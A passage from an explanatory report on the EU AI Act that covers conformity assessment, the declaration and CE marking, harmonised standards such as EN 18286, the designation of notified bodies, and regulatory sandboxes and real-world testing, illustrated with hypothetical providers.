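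The wording suggests that the Commission, not A, selects the assessor. This would improve on the ordinary procedure, because the notified body would have less reason to please A in the hope of future business. But Article 75 sets no deadline or criteria for the Commission's choice, so A could wait some time before the assessment begins.

The arrangement also gives the AI Office two roles that can conflict. If the software later turned out to mistake certain accents for anger, the Office would have to act against a system that had passed an assessment it was responsible for.

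### The declaration, the CE marking and the database

After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity. Annex V requires the declaration to identify the system and the provider and to list any harmonised standards used. It must also state that the system complies with the Act and, if the system processes personal data, with data protection law. If a notified body took part, the declaration must identify that body and its certificate. The provider must keep the declaration for ten years.

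The provider assumes responsibility for meeting the requirements by drawing up the declaration, even if a notified body has certified the system. E could not defend itself simply by pointing out that the notified body had overlooked the same problem.

The provider then adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and electrical goods sold in the EU. For software such as B's, this can be a digital mark that users can easily reach through the interface. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the letters. B's tool would have no such number, but few recruiters are likely to know that this means no notified body was responsible for the assessment.

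Before launch, B must also register itself and the tool in the EU database. The entry includes the intended purpose, a short description of the tool's inputs and logic, the countries where it is available, the instructions and a copy of the declaration. The technical file and test reports stay with B unless an authority requests them.

The registration rules differ for the other examples:

- E's software goes into a non-public section if it is for law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control.
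- F does not have to register its software in the AI database, because the duty covers only systems in Annex III.
- Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

Public authorities must also register their use of Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure. If a ministry uses B's tool, an applicant can find that out from the database. Private employers have no such duty, so the database will show that B's tool exists but usually not which companies use it to rank applicants.

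### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change after launch that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. This applies whether the provider will sell the modified system to others or only an existing customer will use it.

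A company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants needs a new assessment if it adds a function that recommends which employees to dismiss, because the tool then has a new purpose, but not if it corrects a typing error on the recruiters' screen. The answer is less clear when the tool uses another company's model and that supplier replaces it with a newer version, because the tool may then rank the same applicants differently even though its provider has changed nothing. The provider would have to repeat its tests and decide whether the change affects compliance. To avoid unexpected changes, it could ask the supplier for a fixed version of the model and advance notice of replacements.

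Some systems continue to learn after sale. Article 43(4) allows these systems to change without a new assessment if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical file. Suppose B's tool adjusts its scores each week according to which applicants recruiters invite. B could specify in the file which scores may change and by how much, and have the tool return to the previous version if the gap between men and women exceeds two percentage points.

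Annex IV requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical measures that keep the system compliant, so a general statement that "the model may improve over time" would not be enough.

A provider that uses internal control decides for itself whether a change to its system is substantial. This gives it an incentive to treat doubtful changes as minor, and the authorities may not learn of its decision until they ask for the file. A provider certified by a notified body must inform that body of any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and the body decides whether to carry out a new assessment or issue a supplement to the certificate.

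### What an assessment costs

According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, the Commission estimates that compliance will add €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. This figure comes second-hand from a trade news site and covers all compliance, not just the assessment. It is also a forecast, since no provider has yet had to complete an assessment under the Act. For the same reason, nobody can yet measure how long these assessments take or how often they miss a fault.

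If the estimate is roughly right, the effect of the cost depends on how many customers a provider has. With 100 customers, the cost is about €240 to €400 each. The provider of a specialist tool with three customers would have to recover about €8,000 to €13,500 from each. Some providers may therefore discontinue niche products or keep them out of the EU, while the cost would be minor for a large provider.

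### Is self-assessment enough?

In seven of the eight areas of Annex III, providers assess their own systems. Critics can point to a conflict of interest, since B earns nothing until the tool passes, and B chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results. Even an honest assessment can be too optimistic, because the people who spent a year building a tool may not think of the test that would expose its weakness.

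Self-assessment is common in product safety law, but faults in a recruitment tool are harder to see than faults in a toy. Parents notice when a toy breaks into sharp pieces, but an applicant whom a biased tool ranks eightieth sees only a rejection and cannot compare it with thousands of other applicants' results. A mistake that B misses before launch could therefore stay hidden for years.

Defenders reply that liability and later checks give providers reason to be careful. B has to sign the declaration and keep the evidence, and an authority can ask for both. If its assessment is careless, B can be fined or lose access to the EU market. Customers also have reason to check because, as Mills notes, they cannot pass their own compliance risk to the vendor. A large employer may demand B's test results before signing a contract, even if no inspector ever visits B.

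Outside assessment costs more and takes longer than internal assessment, and it requires experts who are already scarce. The provider usually chooses and pays the notified body, which may be reluctant to lose a client. A certificate also does not rule out fraud. In the PIP scandal, exposed in 2010, a French manufacturer filled breast implants with industrial silicone even though a notified body had approved its quality system.

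The argument from later checks depends on how strong those checks are. Suppose B could save €40,000 by skipping most of the work, and an authority examines one recruitment tool in a hundred each year. The fine would have to exceed €4 million for the expected penalty in a single year to be larger than the saving. But for small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. With a turnover of €5 million and a ceiling of 3%, B would pay at most €150,000. Fines alone would therefore not deter a small provider unless inspections were much more frequent, although an order to withdraw its only product might.

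For now, requiring a notified body for every Annex III system would probably produce long queues and hurried assessments. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can later extend all or part of the Annex VII procedure to the other seven Annex III areas, taking into account how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

To make that decision well, the Commission will need evidence that does not come from the providers. Authorities could take a random sample of self-assessed recruitment tools, repeat the tests in their technical files and publish how often the results differ. If a large share of the tools failed, there would be a strong case for requiring outside assessment in recruitment without waiting for similar evidence from other areas.

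## Technical standards and notified bodies

Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and company B has to decide for itself what that means for its recruitment tool. Harmonised standards are meant to turn such phrases into criteria an assessor can check. They should also give notified bodies a common basis for assessing products such as company E's face-search software.

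### Turning a legal phrase into a test

In B's bias test, the tool shortlisted 48% of the men and 45% of the women, a gap of three percentage points against a limit of two. If B had tested only 200 men and 200 women, the margin of error on the gap would be about ten points either way (at the usual 95% confidence level), so B could conclude almost nothing. With 5,000 of each, the margin is about two points, and the true gap is probably between one and five points.

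A standard could set the minimum sample size, the groups to compare and how to treat the margin of error. Two assessors with the same data should then reach the same verdict. The two-point limit is harder to standardise, because a general standard has to work for exam scoring and tumour detection as well as recruitment. Providers will probably keep choosing some limits themselves, but have to justify them by a prescribed method.

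In February 2026 the European Commission explained how it will judge the standards, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and it should not reinterpret the law. Its requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. That last criterion suits a bias test better than a quality management standard, which covers how a company works.

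### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

Since 1985 many EU product laws have contained only essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. The procedure for the AI Act is the usual one:

1. The Commission sends a standardisation request to the recognised European standards bodies. For AI it asked CEN and CENELEC in 2023, and amended the request in 2025 to match the final law.
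2. Their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which dates from June 2021, drafts the standards. National standards bodies appoint its experts.
3. The national bodies put each draft out for public comment, a stage called the enquiry.
4. The members of CEN and CENELEC hold a formal vote and ratify the text.
5. The Commission checks the text against the Act and the request.
6. If it is satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

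Only the last step creates the presumption of conformity. If B follows a cited standard, the authorities must presume that B meets the requirements the standard covers, though they can still prove otherwise. B can also demonstrate compliance without following the standard. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

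The Commission also follows the drafting closely. In February 2026 it had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They explain the law to the experts but don't vote or write the text. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

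The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, is unsuitable for Article 17 of the Act because it has a different objective and rests on a different concept of risk. ISO's management standards usually treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own goals, whereas the Act is about harm to people. A company with an ISO 42001 certificate can reuse some of its procedures, but the certificate gives it no presumption of conformity.

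### The first finished standard: EN 18286

JTC 21 therefore wrote its own standard on quality management. While it was a draft, it had the number prEN 18286. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as "home-grown", and it went through these stages:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | Public consultation opens |
| 27 December 2025 | Consultation closes |
| 11 June 2026 | Formal vote closes |
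| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| By 30 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish it as EN 18286:2026 |
| 14 October 2026 | The citation in the Official Journal takes effect |

The consultation opened seven weeks late, according to the stage record in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. That record still forecast publication for the end of January 2027, so the later stages took about six months less than planned. The Commission cited the standard through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists as the official source. It announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

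The standard tells a provider how to set up, run and maintain the quality management system that Article 17 requires. It covers governance, control over the system's life cycle, and documentation. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, notes that the draft defines quality by compliance with the law and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Ordinary quality standards put customer satisfaction first. A recruitment tool that saves time and rejects older applicants might satisfy an employer, but it would not count as good quality under the draft.

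The draft applied to providers of any size, wherever they were based. It allowed a company to build the requirements into its existing quality system. Company F, which makes the software for reading scans, could extend its medical device procedures, provided it added all the controls in the standard.

An assessor might ask B for its written procedure for approving a new version of the tool, then pick a recent version and look for the records. If the procedure requires two signatures and the file has only one, B has a fault to correct. Checking records against a written procedure is much easier than judging whether a company has a "good" quality system.

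EN 18286 covers a company's procedures, not the performance of its products, so B could follow it fully and still sell a biased tool. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it says, "This standard changes everything." The standard helps B with the first of the three checks in its internal assessment, on the quality management system, but B still needs its own evidence that the tool meets Articles 9 to 15. E gains less, because following this standard alone does not exempt it from assessment by a notified body. CEN-CENELEC also called the standard "harmonized" in July, but companies that followed it had no presumption of conformity until October.

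### The other drafts

The remaining standards were at very different stages in July 2026, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026):

| Subject | Draft | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public consultation until 30 July |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public consultation until 30 July |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public consultation until 20 August |
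| Taxonomy | prEN 18288 | Public consultation until 16 July |
| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | Consultation finished, with another vote to come |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |

The list has no general standard on accuracy. JTC 21 planned to cover accuracy and robustness in the second part of a framework whose first part covers logging, so an "appropriate level of accuracy" may be among the last requirements to get a test.

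The Commission cited EN 18286 about nine and a half months after the consultation on it ended. At the same pace, it would cite the risk management standard in May 2027 and the logging standard in June. If the consultations on bias and data started in September 2026 and lasted two months, it would cite the standards on those subjects in August or September 2027. B would then have about three months to apply them before the high-risk rules start on 2 December.

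This timetable is optimistic. It is harder for experts to agree on how to measure discrimination than on how a company should keep its records, and any standard that fails a vote or the Commission's check would need more time. B would do better to build its tests from the public drafts now and adjust them later. Most of the work, such as collecting representative test data, will be useful whatever the final text requires.

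### Common specifications as a fallback

If the standards don't arrive or are not good enough, the Commission can write its own technical rules, called common specifications, under Article 41. Following them creates the same presumption of conformity as following the standards. They are somewhat stricter than standards because a provider that does not follow them has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

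The Commission can adopt common specifications only if two conditions hold. First, the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline, departed from the request or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must contain no suitable standard, and none must be likely within a reasonable time. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, so the first condition should be met. Whether the second is met is debatable while work on the draft standards continues.

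The Commission replied to the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications, but would reconsider if the finished standards failed its check. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would be quicker to produce but gives no presumption of conformity, so E could not use it to avoid a notified body.

Common specifications have drawbacks. They would need many of the same scarce experts as the standards do, and the Commission has to repeal a specification once it cites a standard on the same subject, so companies might have to adapt twice. But if the bias standard fails and the Commission finds out only in autumn 2027, it will have no time to replace it. The Commission could prepare a short specification on bias and data now and adopt it only if necessary.

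### How an organisation becomes a notified body

If G, a German testing company, wants to assess biometric systems such as E's, it must go through the designation procedure in Articles 28 to 39 of the Act.

G applies to Germany's notifying authority and describes the types of AI system it wants to assess. It normally attaches a certificate from the national accreditation body, which has examined G's competence. Without a certificate, G has to supply other evidence that it meets the requirements.

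DATUREX's *Recital 126* lists independence, competence, absence of conflicts of interest and suitable cybersecurity among the requirements. G cannot assess software it helped to design, and it must not sell consultancy that could compromise its judgement. If it advised E on how to test faces in poor light, it should not later certify the result. G also needs liability insurance and enough permanent staff who understand the relevant technology, data and law. It can subcontract some of the work if the client agrees, but it remains fully responsible.

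If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states through NANDO, the Commission's database of notified bodies. The Commission and those states have two weeks to object if G has an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other evidence. G can start work if nobody objects. Otherwise, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether the designation is justified.

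According to DATUREX's *Identification numbers and lists of notified bodies*, the Commission gives each body a single identification number, even one that works under several laws, and must publish an up-to-date list of the bodies and their activities. E can therefore use the list to check whether G may assess face-search software or only, say, emotion recognition. If G stops meeting the requirements, the authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation.

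A certificate from one country is valid throughout the EU, so without the objection period, a lenient authority in one state could let weak assessors into all the others. The AI Office has also asked member states to nominate representatives to a permanent group where notifying authorities discuss such issues.

### Bodies that already work under product laws

Many likely candidates for designation under the AI Act already assess medical devices, lifts or other products. Under Article 43(3), a body designated under one of the product laws in Section A of Annex I can also check the AI requirements for those products, if its notifying authority has examined its independence, internal expertise and certain other qualities. The Act also lets such a body reuse its existing documents when it applies for an AI designation.

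In its November 2025 proposal, the Commission wanted the AI Omnibus to go further by letting a body make a single application and undergo a single assessment for both laws, where the product law provides for this. Two authorities would then not have to check the same insurance policy and staff contracts. The proposal also required bodies already designated under product laws to apply for an AI designation within 18 months. This would make it harder for a body with long experience of scanners but little of machine learning to continue on its old designation. A document on IPEX, an information platform for the EU's parliaments, lists guidelines on the competences and designation of these bodies among the Commission's forthcoming guidance.

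### Will there be enough assessors?

No reliable figure exists for how many bodies had been designated under the AI Act by late 2026, but the number is probably small. Organisations have been able to apply since August 2025, but only where a notifying authority existed, and many states were late in appointing one. In Germany, which has a large testing industry, the implementing law cleared the upper house of parliament only in July 2026. Germany's association of TÜV testing companies then called for notification procedures to be set up quickly, in a press release carried by Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026).

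The EU's medical devices regulation shows how certification by notified bodies can fall behind demand. The regulation entered into force in May 2017, but the first notified body was not designated under it until January 2019. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications, and the bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of existing devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on the device's risk, because hospitals might otherwise have lost devices they needed.

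The comparison holds for the supply of assessors, because designation is slow under both laws and few people understand both complex products and the rules for them. If the first AI designation also took twenty months from August 2025, it would come in April 2027, only eight months before the rules apply to biometric systems.

The AI Act is unlikely to cause a general queue for notified bodies on the scale seen with medical devices. The medical devices regulation required new certificates for thousands of products already on sale, whereas the AI Act exempts existing systems until their design changes significantly. Most providers of Annex III systems can also assess their own systems without a notified body.

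Late standards could still create a serious bottleneck for biometric systems. If the standards are incomplete in December 2027, every new biometric system on the Annex III list will need assessment by a notified body, which will have to judge the system without a full set of agreed tests. There would be more assessments, and each would take longer.

The comparison is closest for medical AI, because companies like F will depend on the same bodies that have struggled with the device rules. A planned reform of those rules could reduce the work. The TÜV-Verband, the same German association, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the concern is reasonable, because shortening the queue by skipping assessments could leave dangerous faults undetected.

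### Who writes the standards?

Standards on bias can involve choices that are not purely technical. A standard might require B to compare the shortlisting rates of all men and all women, or only of those with equal qualifications. If women in an industry have had fewer chances to gain experience, a tool that fails the first measure could pass the second. Engineers can explain the difference, but they have no special authority to decide which kind of fairness the law should protect.

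Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about this process in July 2025. The Court of Justice ruled in the James Elliott case in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so the group argues that the people who write them should work as openly as other lawmakers. It wants the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings made public. The Ombudsman's letter opening the inquiry also records the group's complaint that big technology companies dominate JTC 21.

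The Commission disputes this picture. It cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weak evidence of balance. The results are on a restricted-access platform, an "independent" expert could be a consultant with industry clients, and a company that pays someone to attend every meeting may have more influence than three volunteers. The Commission has no official statistics, and the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

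CEN and CENELEC also replied to the inquiry. Under their rules, working documents stay within the participating bodies, but every draft goes through a public enquiry open to all interested parties. They say they have done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers. Outsiders can use these to follow the work and comment on drafts, but not to find out who proposed or opposed a clause.

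Some public-interest groups have a role inside the committee. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group that drafted EN 18286, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, while the environmental coalition ECOS mostly observes. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year from the EU, but that money has to pay for its work on all kinds of standards. These groups can argue for changes, but the national standards bodies cast the formal votes. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by ANEC and fellow consumer organisation BEUC, calls for legal limits on what harmonised standards can cover and for more civil society participation.

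The Commission's main defence is that standards need industry's expertise. If JTC 21 applied the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups, companies that develop AI could not take part. This is a good argument against excluding these companies but not against disclosure, since engineers can state who pays them and still take part.

The Commission also argues that drafts have no legal effect before citation. A 2024 judgment gives the public a right of access to finished harmonised standards, but the Commission says the judgment does not cover drafts or minutes, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In April 2026 the Ombudsman noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court had not decided whether the public interest could also justify releasing documents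 about the standard-setting process.

The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several non-binding suggestions. JTC 21 could start by publishing the affiliations of the experts working on the two draft standards on bias and data. Those drafts raise some of the hardest questions about fundamental rights, and in July they had not yet reached public consultation.

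## Guidance, sandboxes and real-world tests before launch

Company B can assess its recruitment tool and put it on sale without speaking to an authority. If it wants an official view first, it can ask for advice or apply to a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which a provider develops or tests a system before sale. With permission, it can also test the tool on real job applicants outside a sandbox. None of these replaces the conformity assessment.

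### Asking a national authority for advice

Article 70(8) allows but does not require national authorities to give advice on the Act, particularly to smaller companies, so B has no right to an answer. If a question also concerns another EU law, the authority consults the body responsible for that law where appropriate. For example, a question about testing for ethnic bias would normally involve the data protection authority. Germany and Austria have opened service desks for questions about the Act.

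An informal answer does not bind the authorities. Suppose a help desk tells B that its tool is not high-risk because a recruiter makes every final decision. The answer is wrong because the tool profiles people. If B relies on the answer and skips the conformity assessment, an inspector can still order B to comply. The EU courts protect a company's trust in official assurances only if the assurances were precise, unconditional, consistent with the law and given by an authorised source.

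The answer could still help B if the authority considered a fine, since it would suggest that B had not been careless. B should therefore ask in writing, describe the tool fully and keep the reply. An answer from one country's authority also does not bind the authorities in other countries where B sells the tool.

### How a sandbox works

Sandboxes began in financial regulation, where the United Kingdom introduced the first in 2016, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a European Parliament research note (Marcelin, 2026). The AI Act's sandboxes are for AI systems, while developers of general-purpose models have informal dialogue with the AI Office instead.

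Articles 57 and 58 set the framework, and the Commission filled in the details with Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487 of 10 November 2026. The preamble to the final rules appears in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026). An earlier draft, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), shows how the Commission planned the individual steps. For B, they would be:

1. **Application.** B fills in a form about itself and its project. It can apply together with an employer that wants to use the tool. Under the draft, a system already on the market qualifies only if the provider is going to modify it substantially.
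2. **Selection.** The authority must answer within three months, and B can appeal against a refusal.
3. **Plan.** B and the authority agree on the aims, the timetable, the legal requirements they will examine and the safeguards.
4. **Supervised work.** B develops and tests the tool while the authority advises on risks and on how to reduce them.
5. **Exit.** The authority writes a report on the work and its results. If B asks, it also provides written proof of the activities B successfully completed.

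The draft lists five selection criteria: the applicant's need for a sandbox, what regulators could learn, the public benefit, the maturity and economic viability of the proposal, and how innovative the system is. B's tool is one of many that rank applicants, but according to the final preamble, novelty can also lie in how a company meets the legal requirements. Many other companies share B's question about how far it must trace the text that company A used to train the underlying model. An application built around that question would have a better chance than a request for help with paperwork.

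Small and medium-sized companies take part in sandboxes for free, apart from exceptional costs, and get priority if they meet the criteria. Under the final rules, public bodies pay on the same terms, and an authority can charge larger companies the actual cost of its services.

A stay in a sandbox has no fixed maximum length. It has to suit the project's complexity, and the authority can extend it. Marcelin cites research by Claudio Novelli and colleagues, who argue that a system in early development needs different support from one that is nearly finished. B might enter the sandbox early, to choose its measure of bias, or late, to check whether its evidence is sufficient.

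Because B's tool processes personal data, the data protection authority must take part in the supervision. If testing reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, B has to reduce it. If B cannot do so effectively, the supervisors can temporarily or permanently suspend the test or B's participation, and must inform the AI Office of any suspension.

### Using personal data collected for another purpose

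Article 59, which applies only in sandboxes, lets some participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for a different purpose if their system serves a substantial public interest in a listed area, such as health, the environment or public administration. Company F could use it to train its tumour-detection software on old hospital scans. Recruitment is not a listed area, so B would need another legal basis to reuse old job applications.

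F may use the scans only if anonymised or synthetic data would be inadequate for the purpose. It must keep the scans in a separate, protected environment, prevent the work from affecting decisions about the patients, and delete the data afterwards. The authority publishes a short summary of the project.

### What the exit report is worth

The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* requires notified bodies and market surveillance authorities to take the sandbox exit report and written proof "positively into account", to speed up the conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". The preamble to the final rules states that leaving a sandbox does not amount to approval or create a presumption of conformity.

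The report should be most useful to company E, whose face-search software may need a notified body. If E had already tested the software on realistic night-time footage in a sandbox, the notified body could accept those results and spend its time on the rest of the assessment, though it could repeat the tests if it doubted them. A notified body can also join the work during the sandbox, provided this does not compromise its independence. E would then learn early if the body found E's test method inadequate.

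B assesses its own tool, so there is no outside assessment to speed up. It can put the report in its technical file and show it to an inspector or a hesitant customer. But the report describes the version B tested in the sandbox, so it will become less useful with each update.

Participation in a sandbox has the same legal effect throughout the EU, under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*. A German authority therefore cannot disregard an exit report just because it comes from Spain, but like a Spanish authority, it only has to take the report positively into account.

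The public may never see the report, because it can be published only if the provider and the authority both explicitly agree. Even the Commission and the AI Board need the provider's consent to read it. A company whose tool did badly has little reason to agree, so the published reports will probably give too favourable a picture. The annual reports that each authority must publish could correct this if they also cover failed projects.

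### Protection from fines and remaining liability

If a participant keeps to the plan and the conditions and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for breaching the Act. The same applies to other laws if the authority responsible for them took part in the supervision and gave guidance. B could avoid a data protection fine if the data protection authority was involved, but a labour inspectorate that was not involved could still penalise B under its own rules.

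The protection has three limits:

- It covers only fines. The authorities keep their power to order corrections or stop a test.
- B remains liable for damage to other people. An applicant who loses a job offer because of a faulty test can still sue.
- It depends on B's conduct. If the plan allows tests on 10,000 old applications and B secretly adds live ones, B loses the protection.

The wording also leaves some doubt about who is protected from fines. The sentence on liability covers "providers and prospective providers", whereas the one on fines mentions only "prospective providers". B is protected on either reading because it has not yet sold its tool. The protection may not literally apply to a company that brings back a system already on sale to modify it. The legislators may not have intended the difference, but such a company should ask the authority about it before signing the plan.

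Article 57 also doesn't specify how long the protection lasts. The protection most naturally covers what B does in the sandbox. If the authority approved a test method there and B still uses it a year after launch, B would have a good argument against a fine but could still be fined.

### The 2027 deadline and the EU-level sandbox

Every member state must have at least one national sandbox running by 2 August 2027. A state can share one with other states or join an existing one that gives its companies equivalent coverage. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but most states were far from ready. Only Spain had a working sandbox in August 2025, according to a count by the researcher Deirdre Ahern that Marcelin cites. Five states were setting one up, four had announced plans and sixteen had not communicated any. The count doesn't account for the remaining state.

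The Commission is partly to blame, because its implementing rules came out three months after the original deadline. States that started earlier had to design their sandboxes without those rules.

The new date is late for companies that want help before the high-risk rules begin on 2 December 2027. If B applies on the day a sandbox opens in August, it may not get an answer until 2 November. That would leave one month, which is hardly enough to agree on a plan, let alone carry out the tests. A company in this position would do better to look for a pilot scheme, which the Commission encourages even where a state has not yet formally appointed its authorities.

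Article 57(3a) of the final law also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to run an EU-level sandbox. According to CMS, the original proposal provided for a sandbox from 2028, but the final article sets no date. The sandbox would be for systems that the Office supervises, such as a recruitment tool that A builds on its own model. B, which uses another company's model, would normally apply to a national sandbox.

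Small companies and small mid-caps would have priority access to the AI Office's sandbox. Small mid-caps have fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026) by the law firm Orrick. Under the implementing rules, national sandboxes give priority only to small and medium-sized companies, although Orrick presents priority access as a general benefit for mid-caps. The benefit for mid-caps may be modest, since few companies of this size develop both a general-purpose model and a system based on it.

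### Spain's sandbox

Spain prepared its sandbox with a royal decree in November 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act. The sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. Under the decree, participants apply the requirements to their own systems and then carry out a self-assessment, with guidance from the authorities. This self-assessment is close to the internal control that B will have to carry out, so the sandbox tests whether companies can understand and follow the requirements as well as whether their products work.

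AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency, drew on this experience for the sixteen guides it published in December 2025. Two are introductions, thirteen cover subjects such as risk management, human oversight and technical documentation, and one is a manual of checklists. B can use them even though it never took part, for example to check its technical file for gaps before it signs the declaration of conformity. The guides are not harmonised standards, and following them creates no presumption of conformity. AESIA also wrote them before the AI Omnibus changed the Act.

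The guides are the clearest benefit of the Spanish project so far. But an evaluator can't tell from them whether the 12 participants saved time, or whether their systems became safer than similar ones outside the sandbox. That would require knowing which faults the participants found, how many they would have found anyway, and how much the work cost both sides.

Norway's data protection authority has run a sandbox for AI projects since before the Act. It deals mainly with data protection law, so it covers fewer of B's questions than the Spanish one. Its advantage is that the authority publishes a report on each project, so other companies can read how it applied the law to a particular case. The Spanish guides are easier to use as a checklist, but readers learn less from them about how an authority decides a borderline case.

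### Testing on real people outside a sandbox

If B only wants to know how the tool performs on real applications, it may not need months of guidance. Article 60 allows B to test the tool in real-world conditions outside a sandbox.

Suppose B wants to try its tool with three employers. It submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority of the country where the test will take place. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, B can treat the test as approved, except in countries whose law does not recognise tacit approval, where B must wait for a decision. B must also register the test in the EU database, where normally only the authorities can see the entry.

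Tacit approval protects B from a slow authority, but it also allows a test on thousands of people to begin before any official has read the plan. This risk is greatest in countries with new or understaffed authorities.

The test can last up to six months. B can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. Throughout the test, B has to meet several conditions:

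- Qualified people at B and the employers must oversee the test.
- B and the employers must have an agreement that sets out who is responsible for what.
- People who are vulnerable because of age or disability must have suitable protection.
- It must be possible to reverse or disregard the tool's results.

The last condition affects how B designs the test. If an employer rejects an applicant because of a low score and fills the job, that decision is hard to undo. B could avoid this by having recruiters decide as usual and comparing their choices with the tool's ranking afterwards.

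Applicants must also give informed consent. B has to tell them, among other things, what the test is for, how long it lasts and how to ask for a result to be reversed. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted. But a person who needs a job may be afraid to refuse a request that comes with the application form. The employer could reduce the pressure by not letting recruiters see who agreed. Consent can also distort the results. If older applicants refuse more often, B will learn less about how the tool treats them.

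There is an exception for law enforcement. E could test its software for the police without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that the test has no negative effect on the people in the footage and E deletes their data afterwards. Those people would probably never learn of the test, so they could not complain about a breach of these conditions.

The authority can request information, carry out unannounced inspections, and order B to change the test. It can suspend or end the test if there is a serious incident or B breaks the conditions. B must report serious incidents and stop the test if it cannot immediately reduce the risk. B is liable for any damage. Article 60 does not give B the protection from fines that sandbox participants have.

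### Tests of medical devices, cars and aircraft

Article 60 originally covered only the uses in Annex III. The European Parliament and Council extended it to the products in Section A of Annex I, so F can now use it for its medical software. F still has to follow the separate rules on clinical studies, including any ethical review.

For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests. A state that wants to allow them must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission of it. The company and the authority must then agree on a plan, so the authority's silence does not count as approval. The framework does not have to require that results can be reversed. This makes sense for a self-driving car, which cannot undo a turn, but it makes safety depend more heavily on the plan.

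These provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*. Providers will probably make little use of them for Annex III systems before December 2027. Until then, B can sell its tool without meeting the high-risk requirements, so it has little reason to request a supervised test.

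### Do sandboxes speed up approval?

There is no evidence yet on whether an exit report shortens a conformity assessment under the Act. In *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Germany's federal regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, presents easier and faster market access as an aim of the sandbox scheme.

The nearest evidence comes from finance. Marcelin reports studies suggesting that sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and increased venture investment in the sector, though more investment is not evidence of safer products. The World Bank also found benefits, but warned that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh them. Many financial firms need a licence before they can serve customers, so a sandbox can let them start sooner. B needs no licence, and a sandbox could even delay its launch. If B applied in September 2027, waited three months for an answer and spent six months on the tests,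 it would finish in June 2028 at the earliest.

The benefits of sandboxes are hard to judge because authorities can prefer mature and economically viable proposals, and the companies behind them would often do well without help. If participants later reach the market faster than other companies, the sandbox may not be the reason. A fairer test would compare participants with applicants that narrowly missed a place. Where a sandbox has more suitable applicants than places, the authority could choose among them by lot and track both those it admits and those it turns away.

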